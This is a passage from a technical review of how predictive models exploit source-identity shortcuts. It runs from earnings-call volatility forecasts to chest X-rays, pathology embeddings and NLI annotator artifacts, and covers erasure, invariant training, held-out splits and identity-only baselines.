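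An eraser fitted on 90 companies uses no data from a 91st, so the new company's mean may differ from the others in directions that the eraser leaves in place. If the new company is an airline, the eraser may still remove its airline vocabulary, because it was fitted on other airlines. Researchers can test how well the eraser works on new companies by leaving some out when they fit it, then checking whether a nearest-neighbour search still matches calls from the same left-out company.

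*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on text embeddings, using LEACE to remove information about a text's language or source. In a search for Swiss court summaries across German and Italian, erasure raised the share of correct first results from 18% to 83% with one model. Erasers fitted on one collection also did no harm on unrelated benchmarks, though those benchmarks tested the quality of the embeddings, not whether identity was gone. But in a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles, erasing the outlet didn't improve search. DEC has 20 calls per company, more than a handful but far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of texts per class in most of the successful cases.

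Removing more directions can also remove content. In Kiepura and colleagues' Swiss collection, removing the two directions with the most variance raised the top-ten success rate from 49% to 97%, but removing 22 or 23 raised it only to 88%. Erasing the identity of 90 companies could take up to 89 directions.

### Needed or enough

Replacement does the opposite of erasure, keeping identity and discarding the text. In Yu and colleagues' Random(Ticker) test, a random code for each company matched the accuracy of the transcript embeddings. This tests whether identity is enough for prediction. Erasure is a separate test of whether a predictor needs identity, and neither result implies the other.

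Two invented cases show why. In one, two airlines always have a volatility of 6 and two banks always have 2. In the other, an airline has a volatility of 6 when fuel prices rise and 2 when they fall, while an oil producer has the reverse. Fuel prices rise half the time. In both cases, the best constant forecast is 4, with an MSE of 4.

| Case | Full information | Identity only | Individual identity erased |
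|---|---|---|---|
| Two airlines and two banks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline and oil producer | 0 | 4 | 4 |

For the airlines and banks, a company code is enough for perfect forecasts, but it isn't needed, because the industry's vocabulary gives the same forecasts after the researcher erases everything that distinguishes one airline or bank from the other. For the airline and the oil producer, news about fuel prices is useless to a predictor that doesn't know which company it affects. Knowing only the company isn't enough either, because both companies have the same average volatility.

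Random(Ticker) therefore doesn't show whether Yu and colleagues' transcript models depended on the identity of individual companies. The models could have reached the same accuracy by using industry and size.

A researcher can also replace only the company's part of the vector by subtracting the company's average and adding another company's. In the two-airline example, this moves Northgate's bad quarter from (3, 1) to (−5, −3), where Westmere's bad quarter lies. This is like swapping names in the text, and the researcher can measure in the same way how far the forecast moves towards the other company's average. An advantage over erasure is that the new vector lies among those of real calls, which the predictor has learned to handle. But the swap also changes lasting attributes, so the two companies should be in the same industry and of similar size.

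### Training that discourages the cue

Instead of removing a cue from the vectors, researchers can train the predictor not to rely on it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does this by splitting the training data into environments, such as different sources or periods, and favouring rules that work equally well in all of them. It minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ ‖∇Rₑ(w · f)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

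where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, f is the predictor's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if multiplying all of the outputs by a number w slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in some environment. If a cue is more reliable in one environment than in another, a predictor that relies on it will be too confident in one or too cautious in the other, and either raises the penalty.

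In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They trained only a linear classifier on fixed embeddings from DistilBERT, a small language model. They created shortcuts in each dataset in three ways. One was to insert a word that matched the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the shortcut pointed to the wrong label.

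IRM was more accurate than ordinary training on this reversed test in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training set, where the shortcut still worked. Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring cue, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. When they reversed that link, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%.

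Their test with actors' names is the closest to a test with company names, because a language model already associates real names with other information. They inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones. A misleading name lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained model by 18.6 points. A weak IRM penalty reduced this drop to 14.6 points and slightly improved overall test accuracy, from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the drop to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%. The 4.9-point drop is small partly because opposite effects in positive and negative reviews partly cancelled out.

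IRM requires environments in which the shortcut's strength varies while the useful signal stays the same. If the shortcut is equally strong everywhere, IRM cannot identify it and does no better than ordinary training. For earnings calls, each year could serve as an environment, but if a company's volatility hardly changes from year to year, its identity would look like a stable cue that IRM should keep. The first half of 2020 offers more variation because past company averages forecast volatility badly then. But the pandemic may also have changed what the same words implied about future volatility, in which case IRM could discard useful content along with identity.

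## Data splits and identity-only baselines

Masking and erasure change a predictor's inputs. Researchers can also keep the inputs the same and change the test, by choosing which calls to hold out and which simple methods to compare the predictor with. A poor choice of either can completely hide a shortcut.

### Four ways to hold out calls

DEC is what economists call panel data, because it follows the same units over several periods. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (Cerqua, Letta and Pinto, 2024) describes two ways a test on such data can be too easy. Cross-sectional leakage occurs when the same or similar units appear in both the training and test sets. Temporal leakage occurs when the training set contains information from the test period or later.

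In an invented dataset, 100 companies have 20 quarterly calls each, and two methods forecast the volatility after each call. The identity lookup predicts a company's average in the training data, or the overall average if the company isn't in the training data. The text reader predicts from the news in the call, without any information about which company held it. Always predicting the overall average gives an error of 0.30 under every split.

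| Split | Identity lookup | Text reader | Question the split answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: any 20% of calls | 0.20 | 0.24 | How well can the method fill gaps in the records of known companies? |
| By time: the last four quarters | 0.23 | 0.26 | How well will it forecast next quarter for known companies? |
| Company-disjoint: 20 companies | 0.30 | 0.24 | How well does it work for other companies in a period it knows? |
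| Disjoint in both company and time | 0.30 | 0.26 | How well will it forecast next quarter for a new company? |

The first three splits each train on 1,600 calls and test on 400. The last one trains on 80 companies in the first 16 quarters (1,280 calls) and tests on the other 20 companies in the last four quarters (80 calls). The remaining 640 calls are unused because they share a company or a quarter with the test set.

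The lookup does better under the random split than under the time split because companies' usual levels drift in this example, and the random split puts calls from both before and after the one it is forecasting in the training set. The text reader does better when its training set covers the test quarters because it can learn how the market reacted to events in those quarters.

The lookup seems the better method under either of the first two splits, but it does worse than the other method when companies are held out. A researcher can use the same comparison to test whether a predictor relies on recognising companies, even if its method is unknown. The researcher trains it once with the test companies' earlier calls and once with the same number of calls by other companies, then scores both versions on the same later calls. If the error is 0.23 for the first version and 0.30 for the second,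 the first was relying on recognising the companies.

Cerqua and colleagues recommend choosing the split by the purpose of the prediction. For forecasting, they advise a time split, where the same units can appear in both the training and test sets because the forecaster will meet them again. For filling in outcomes that exist for only some units, they advise holding out whole units. They reject the random split for both, and warn that separating both units and periods may be too strict for some purposes. This advice is sound for judging how useful a forecast will be, but a time split can't show that the forecast came from the content of earnings calls, because a model that only looks up the company's identity passes it too.

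Their own experiments show how much temporal leakage can inflate a model's measured performance. They used data on 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019 to predict, among other things, whether a county's income per person would fall. A random forest had an average AUC of 0.759 with leakage and 0.708 without it. For 2009, the year of the Great Recession, the figures were 0.692 and 0.442, so without leakage the forecasts were worse than guessing. Some of the models with leakage also used predictors from the same year as the outcome, so the split doesn't account for the whole difference.

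A company-disjoint split still lets a predictor benefit from lasting attributes, such as industry. Cerqua and colleagues face a similar problem because neighbouring counties resemble each other, so they hold out whole states. The equivalent for DEC would be to train on ten sectors and test on the eleventh. A large rise in error would suggest that the predictor had relied on industry, although it might also mean that news about banks is expressed differently from news about airlines.

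If the validation set contains companies from the training set, it will favour the settings and length of training that work best for recognising them, even if the final test uses new companies. Yu and colleagues split their earlier quarters at random into training and validation sets because this had worked better in preliminary experiments than a split by time. The random split may have worked better because the split by time kept the most recent third of the calls out of training.

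The training and test sets of the older EC benchmark also share companies. The training set includes 243 of the 272 companies, so at least 83 of the 112 test companies appear in it.

### Baselines that know only the company

When the test companies also appear in the training data, the text model should be compared with a baseline built from the same companies' training data. The simplest such baseline predicts each company's past average (STPEV).

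Another option is a one-hot code, a list with one entry per company in which the company's own entry is 1 and all others are 0. A linear regression on these codes learns each company's training average. With a penalty λ on the squared size of its weights, it predicts

overall average + k/(k + λ) × (company average − overall average)

for a company with k training calls, if the overall average stays fixed. This is the best compromise between the two averages under the variance model when λ equals E/A, the ratio of the variance within companies to the variance between them. In DEC that ratio is about 3, so after eight calls the company average should get a weight of about 8/11. The penalised code is therefore a slightly harder baseline to beat than the plain average, especially when histories are short.

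One random vector per company, as in Random(Ticker), gives only the company's identity to the same network that the text model uses. The random vectors should have roughly the same scale and spread as the embeddings, since these affect how fast the network learns.

None of these three baselines can make a company-specific prediction for a company outside the training data. For such companies, the baseline should be a model that uses known characteristics such as industry, size and past volatility. A text model that doesn't outperform this baseline may still be useful where those characteristics are unavailable, but the comparison gives no evidence that the text adds anything to them.

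A stricter baseline replaces each call's embedding with the average embedding of the company's earlier calls. This keeps the company's identity and lasting attributes but removes the news in the current call. If a network trained on these averages does as well as one trained on the original embeddings, there is no evidence that the current call improved the predictions.

### The share of the gain that identity reproduces

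The results of such a comparison can be summarised in one number:

share = (error without identity − error with identity only) / (error without identity − error with text)

The denominator is the improvement that the text model achieves over a method with neither text nor identity. The numerator is the improvement from identity alone. For DEC, with Random(All), Random(Ticker) and the embeddings of Gemini's summaries, the calculation is

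(0.323 − 0.265) / (0.323 − 0.260) = 0.058 / 0.063 ≈ 92%

This figure is calculated from the errors Yu and colleagues published, each from a single training run, and does not appear in their paper. It is also sensitive to small changes. If the error for Random(Ticker) were 0.270 instead of 0.265, the share would fall to 84%. Using the average error of the six transcript embeddings (0.264) instead of the best one would raise it to 98%.

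The share was about 63% in 2021, 114% in 2022 and 102% in 2023. A share above 100% means the identity-only model had the lower error. Averaged over the three years, the share was about 101% for three-day volatility and 88% for thirty-day volatility.

The share measures only how much of the improvement a researcher could have had without the text. A share of 92% therefore doesn't mean that the text model got 92% of its accuracy from recognising companies. In the invented dataset, the share under the time split is (0.30 − 0.23)/(0.30 − 0.26), or 175%, although the text reader can't recognise companies. The share also becomes meaningless when the text model barely improves on the method without identity, because the denominator is close to zero.

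### Scoring within companies

A predictor can also be scored on how well it distinguishes a company's unusual quarters from its ordinary ones. The usual method subtracts each company's past average from both the outcome and the forecast, then correlates the differences. In this invented example, past volatility averages 2.0 per cent for a utility and 6.0 per cent for a carmaker.

| Company | Quarter | Outcome | Forecast | Outcome minus past average | Forecast minus past average |
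|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Utility | 2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Utility | 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Utility | 4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Carmaker | 1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Carmaker | 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Carmaker | 3 | 5.6 | 6.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Carmaker | 4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The correlation between the eight outcomes and forecasts is 0.98. In the last two columns, the forecast moves in the right direction four times and the wrong direction four times, so the correlation there is zero. The predictor captures only that the carmaker is more volatile than the utility.

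Recent benchmarks still report the first kind of correlation. *MM-FinEval* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 2,045 earnings calls by large American companies from 2019 to 2022. Across all companies, GPT-5.4's forecasts of seven-day volatility correlated at 0.44 with actual volatility. Shu and colleagues conclude that such models can detect relative shifts in market risk. But a model could achieve this correlation by predicting high volatility for companies whose shares are usually volatile, and none of the 19 baselines simply predicts each company's average volatility.

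Their error figures show why simple baselines matter. GPT-5.4's forecasts of seven-day volatility were off by 0.0254 on average. Forecasting zero every time would have been off by only 0.0196, the average volatility in the dataset. The model ranked the calls moderately well but got the level of volatility badly wrong, an error that correlation doesn't measure.

When histories are short, subtracting a company's past average from both its outcomes and its forecasts can create a spurious correlation. If the past average is too high by chance, the next outcome will probably fall below it, and so will a forecast that predicts the overall mean for every company. The two differences then tend to have the same sign. With the rough variances for DEC and eight past calls, this constant forecast would have a correlation of about 0.18 with outcomes within companies, despite containing no information.

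Researchers can avoid this by subtracting each company's average over the test period instead, separately for outcomes and forecasts. A constant forecast then has no variation left, so it earns no credit. This method uses hindsight only to score the forecasts. It needs several test quarters per company, and DEC has 12 from 2021 to 2023.

Economists do much the same when they add fixed effects to a regression. To test a forecast f, they could estimate

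y(c, q) = α(c) + β f(c, q) + error

where the fixed effect α(c) is a separate constant for each company. It absorbs everything about the company that stays the same over the period, whether or not anyone has measured it. In a linear regression, this gives the same β as subtracting each company's average from y and f first. β is 1 if the forecast's movements within companies are the right size on average, and 0 if they are unrelated to the outcomes, as in the table. The regression's overall R² (the share of variance it explains) can be high even when β is 0, because the constants alone explain the differences between companies. The relevant figure is the R² after subtracting the company averages.

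A second set of constants, one per quarter, removes movements that all companies share. Without these constants, a predictor could score well within companies just by detecting that a call took place in spring 2020.

Fixed effects also remove useful information. A transcript may show that an unfamiliar company is heavily indebted and therefore likely to be volatile, but scoring within companies doesn't count this information because it concerns the company's lasting level of volatility. This scoring is therefore appropriate for testing claims about new content, but not the claim that text helps with companies that have no history.

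### Transcripts and analysts' expectations

*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, 2025) provides the best evidence that transcripts add something, and its baseline is much stronger than a company average. It uses 35,203 calls about annual results by 5,370 American companies. A gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, forecasts how analysts expect earnings to change, how much they disagree, and how earnings actually change, at horizons of one, two and three years.

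The baseline has 446 features, including items from the company's latest financial statements and more than 300 firm characteristics, such as measures of size, risk, debt and profitability. Matera then used FinBERT, a language model for financial text, to add embeddings of the managers' prepared remarks. The table gives the R², in per cent, on the latest 30% of observations.

| Target | Years ahead | Without text | With text | Gain in points |
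|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected change in earnings | 1 | 68.45 | 69.35 | 0.90 |
| | 2 | 56.38 | 57.07 | 0.69 |
| | 3 | 49.43 | 50.15 | 0.72 |
| Analysts' disagreement | 1 | 57.91 | 58.55 | 0.64 |
| | 2 | 57.62 | 59.12 | 1.50 |
| | 3 | 51.19 | 52.74 | 1.55 |
| Actual change in earnings | 1 | 54.59 | 55.81 | 1.22 |
| | 2 | 38.02 | 38.80 | 0.78 |
| | 3 | 33.26 | 35.35 | 2.09 |

The text helps in all nine cases, but only a little. By itself it explains roughly 25% to 40% of the variance in analysts' expectations and disagreement, so most of what it contains must overlap with the 446 features.

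Matera also reports that text reduces the mean squared error by about 7% to 13%, which seems inconsistent with the table. The R² values imply a reduction of only 1.3% to 3.5%. The larger figures include an adjustment from the Clark–West test, which compares a model with an extended version of itself. The test adds the squared difference between the two forecasts to the improvement in squared error, because estimating extra weights adds noise even when the new information is useful. With y as the outcome, the adjusted improvement for one observation simplifies to

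2 × (y − forecast without text) × (forecast with text − forecast without text)

This is positive whenever the text moves the forecast towards the outcome, even if the forecast then overshoots by a lot. The test therefore gives evidence that the text contains a signal, and the table shows how much accuracy that signal added.

The design doesn't rule out company identity as the source. The baseline covers many lasting company attributes, so a simple industry or size effect is unlikely. But its listed features include neither a company code nor past analyst disagreement about the company, which might well persist from year to year. The split is by time, so a company can appear in both the training and test sets. Matera masked all numerals to keep figures and dates out of the embeddings, but company and product names remain. A predictor could still use the text to recognise companies and learn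 what the 446 features miss about them.

Another result suggests that identity isn't the whole explanation. Matera had a language model score each call on six qualities, such as optimism and uncertainty. These scores alone had about a quarter to two-fifths of the predictive power of the full embeddings, and six scores could hardly identify one company among thousands. They could still reflect lasting habits if some managers always sound cautious.

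In the other experiment, a language model rewrote the managers' remarks to stress one quality without changing the facts. More optimistic wording raised the predicted change in analysts' expectations by about 35 basis points of the share price. The company's other features stayed fixed, so the predictor evidently responds to more than identity. But this doesn't show that responding to wording made its forecasts more accurate, and a rewrite may also make a company's remarks resemble those of other companies. Adding each company's past outcomes to the baseline and repeating the test on held-out companies would give a clearer answer.

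### Judging small differences

To judge differences of a few thousandths, researchers should train each model several times with different random seeds and report the average and spread. Each run that uses random company vectors should also draw new ones. Repeated runs measure only the variation from training, so a difference that appears in every run may still depend on which companies are in the test set.

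Resampling measures that second kind of uncertainty. A researcher draws 90 companies at random from DEC with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the test calls of each company drawn. The researcher then recomputes the difference in error between the two models and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for the difference. If the range includes zero, the test hasn't established which model is better.

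Resampling single calls would make the range too narrow, because calls from one company are not independent. A model that misjudges a company's usual level will misjudge it every quarter. If each company has n calls and the differences in error are correlated at ρ within a company, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent calls. With 12 calls and an invented ρ of 0.3, that factor is 4.3. The 1,080 test calls from 2021 to 2023 would then give about as much precision as 250 independent ones. Matera's tests use Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between nearby periods, so resampling whole companies would be a useful further check there too.

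Calls from the same quarter also share market conditions, which resampling companies doesn't capture. The published errors for DEC allow a rough check across 12 quarters. Embeddings of Gemini's summaries had an average error 0.006 lower than Random(Ticker), with a standard error of 0.008 if the quarters are independent, which is no evidence of a real advantage for the text. Random(Ticker) had an average error 0.058 lower than Random(All), with a standard error of 0.007, and its error was lower in all 12 quarters.

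## The same shortcut with patients, hospitals and annotators

Researchers in medicine and language processing found this shortcut years before anyone tested for it in earnings calls. Their models had learned to recognise the patient, the hospital or the person who wrote an example. Two tests also used for companies exposed most of these cases. One holds out whole sources, and the other scores a baseline given only the source's identity.

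### Patients

Phones and wearable sensors produce many recordings of each person. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways to split such data. A record-wise split assigns recordings to the training or test set at random, while a subject-wise split keeps all of a person's recordings in the same set, as a company-disjoint split does for each company.

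In their invented example, two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each has ten recordings. Under a record-wise split, a classifier can recognise each person by speed, so it is always right. Under a subject-wise split, the best it can do is assume that slow walkers are ill. This rule misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy is about 50%.

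Saeb and colleagues used real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, walking, climbing or descending stairs, or lying down. The dataset has 10,299 records, each 2.56 seconds long, and they trained a random forest to identify the activity in a record. With record-wise splits, the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. With subject-wise splits, it was 27% when the model was trained on one person and tested on another, and about 7% when it was trained on 29 people and tested on the thirtieth.

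Unlike in the earnings calls, identity alone doesn't help predict the label here. Everyone performed all six activities, so a classifier that knew only who was carrying the phone would be right about one time in six. Recognising the person helps only when combined with the movement data, because the classifier has learned how that person walks or climbs stairs. Neighbouring records from a single walk are probably also near-copies of each other, which makes a random split even easier. Changing the split therefore reveals a problem that an identity-only baseline would miss.

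Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people to check which split estimates error more accurately, then tested the trained classifiers on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise error was close to the error on these new people, while the record-wise error was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people in the dataset rose from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

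They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors. Of these, 28 used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers that gave usable figures, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13.0% with subject-wise splits. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

### The dispute over splitting by person

The journal also published *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a discussion by the paper's authors and two of its reviewers. Max Little argued that subject-wise splits can be wrong too. If each person's data have their own distribution, holding out a person makes the test data unlike the training data, and the predictor may miss patterns it needed to learn from that person. Little also disputed that a record-wise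 split makes the test data depend on the training data, citing a set of voice recordings from people with Parkinson's in which the serial correlation within each person averaged only 0.06.

That low correlation doesn't rule out the shortcut. Serial correlation measures whether one recording's distance from the person's average predicts the next one's, and it leaves out the average itself, which all of the person's recordings share. In the variance model for companies, the quarterly remainders are independent too, yet two volatility values from the same company have a correlation of A/(A + E), or about a quarter in DEC. A predictor can exploit the shared average whenever the same person or company is in both the training and test sets.

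A clinic would face the same mismatch between training and test data, since a new patient will differ from the training patients in just this way. Little's objection is stronger when there are few people. In the activity data, the error fell from 27% to 7% as more people were included in training, so a small subject-wise test can make a method look worse than it would be after training on a large group. The estimate is also unstable, because with four people a single misdiagnosis changes the accuracy by 25 points. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, recommends test sets with 10% to 20% of the data instead of leaving out one case at a time.

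Like Cerqua and colleagues, Varoquaux chooses the split based on what the model is for, testing on new people for diagnosis and on later recordings of the same person for following a known patient. Saeb and colleagues agree, and reject a random split for both uses.

As Little points out, a subject-wise split doesn't remove other shortcuts. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can use signs of age to diagnose people it has never seen, much as a volatility predictor can use a new company's industry. Little suggests running both kinds of split and investigating any difference between them, which is sound advice whichever side is right about the theory.

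### Hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but for only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained image networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. For NIH and Mount Sinai, no patient was in both the training and test sets. The table gives the AUC on each test set.

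| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had a high AUC on the pooled test, 0.931, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. The high score comes from comparisons between hospitals, where ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image already works well. Zech and colleagues tested that ranking as a baseline that ignores the images, and its AUC was 0.861. The baseline scores this high because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from NIH, and with only two groups the AUC is the average of those shares.

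A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But cropping out the token wouldn't have been enough to hide the hospital, just as masking a company's name isn't enough to hide the company. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

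To test whether differences in pneumonia rates cause the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rates at the two hospitals varied from group to group. The column for the hospital alone is calculated with the arithmetic above, not taken from the paper, and assumes that the internal test has the same rates.

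| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital had no predictive value, the network did equally well on internal and external data. As the hospital became more informative, the internal score rose and a gap opened between it and the score on the Indiana data. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment because the researchers changed only the cue's reliability.

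The evidence that the shortcut hurts performance at other hospitals is weaker. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence intervals for the AUCs of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap widely. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC at Indiana than either single-hospital network. But pooling the data made the internal score a poor predictor of performance at a new hospital.

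Collecting all the data at one hospital wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Labeling may also explain part of the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, since Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

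### Hospital traces in recent medical embeddings

Current medical image models show the same weakness. In pathology, developers train foundation models on images of stained tissue, and other researchers train small predictors on their embeddings. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such foundation models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A linear classifier using embeddings from one of them, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

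Part of the accuracy in predicting centres could come from recognising individual slides. The dataset has ten patches per slide, so if cross-validation separated patches from the same slide, the classifier had an advantage like the one in record-wise splits. But de Jong and colleagues also examined how the centre affects mistakes. They classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, then looked at the neighbours that had led to a wrong answer for breast and colon cancer. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

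They also introduced a robustness index, which uses each patch's 50 nearest neighbours:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, compared with 0.74 for Phikon-v2. A score of 1 isn't a high standard, because embeddings with no information about cancer type or centre would also score about 1. This is because the cancer types in this dataset are as unevenly represented as the centres.

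In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) turned this approach into a public benchmark, PathoROB. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), they tested 20 models and found scores from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a case in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples. An average score can hide such cases. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) concludes from the spread of results across images that no model is uniformly robust.

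Further training can reduce the problem. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. (This index uses a different scale from the earlier one, and Virchow2 scored 0.858 on it before fine-tuning.) They also clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node images and measured how well the clusters matched known labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning lowered the match with the hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the match with the presence of cancer from 0.00 to 0.67.

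The fine-tuning data included none of the five hospitals in that comparison, so the change carried over to new sources. The average score on 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6. The authors work for Waiv, the company that released two of the improved models, so an independent replication would be useful. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports a higher index for every model after fine-tuning.

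Companies would be harder to treat this way, because a company's industry and size help to forecast its volatility. Removing them would discard useful information, whereas a model can ignore a scanner's colours without this loss because they are unrelated to a patient's disease.

### Annotators

Paid crowd workers, or annotators, write sentences for many language datasets. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models learn their habits. They fine-tuned BERT on two sets of multiple-choice questions and on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. In one experiment, they added a code identifying its annotator to each example. In another, they tested BERT on examples from groups of five annotators absent from the training data and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size.

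| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Change for five unseen groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The code improved accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain for CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also identify some annotators from their sentences alone. Its F1 scores for the five most productive annotators ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 in CommonsenseQA but were all below 0.5 in MNLI.

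Lower accuracy on new annotators might only mean that those people write harder questions. Geva and colleagues tested this by holding out one of the most productive annotators at a time, then moving 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the questions were just hard, a few examples should barely help. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, while on MNLI it hardly changed. The examples may have taught BERT the annotator's favourite topics as well as their style, but either way it had been relying on familiarity with the writer.

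In MNLI, each worker wrote one sentence of each type for every prompt, so the annotator's code alone predicts almost nothing about the label, unlike the company's code in Random(Ticker). It can still help BERT interpret the text, for instance if one writer contradicts a sentence by adding "not" and another by changing the subject. As with the smartphone data, a baseline given only the source would score near chance and miss BERT's dependence on the annotator's identity.

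### Half of each sentence pair

MNLI also contains a shortcut that doesn't depend on who wrote an example. The first sentence of each pair is the premise, and the second is the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although it should be impossible to know the answer without the premise, the classifier was right 53.9% of the time on MNLI's main test set, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, it scored 67.0% against 34.3%.

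The annotators had left clues by writing each type of sentence in similar ways. Given a premise about two dogs running through a field, an annotator could easily write a true sentence by being less specific than the premise ("There are animals outdoors"), or a possible one by adding a purpose, such as catching a stick. Many used negation to write a false one. Length was also a clue in SNLI, where half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words and punctuation marks in total neither followed from the premise nor contradicted it.

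Gururangan and colleagues then tested three stronger models, which took both sentences as input, separately on the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The drop suggests that it relied partly on the clues. But it must also have used the premises, because 72.7% is about twice the accuracy of guessing, even though the clues had led the simpler classifier to the wrong answer on these examples.

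These clues are a shortcut because a rule such as "negation means contradiction" works on test data from the same collection but fails on pairs written differently. They point directly to the label rather than to the writer, so they aren't an identity shortcut. A new annotator is likely to use negation as well, so holding out annotators wouldn't expose the problem. A partial-input baseline does expose it. Unlike Random(Ticker), this baseline gets the text, but without a part that the task requires.

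*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested two newer models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI examples without the premise, and their accuracy fell to about 35%, the level of guessing. Both models had trained on complete pairs, so they may have failed because the input was unfamiliar, and the result doesn't show that they ignore superficial clues when a premise is present. Ravuru and Srivastava edited complete pairs and found that both models do use some of these clues, including word overlap between the two sentences, though the cues for contradiction that affected BERT did not affect RoBERTa. Their search also found superficial patterns in RewardBench2, a recent dataset of preferences between model answers.

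### How companies compare

The sources in these cases differ in ways that affect both the strength of the shortcut and the test that can reveal it.

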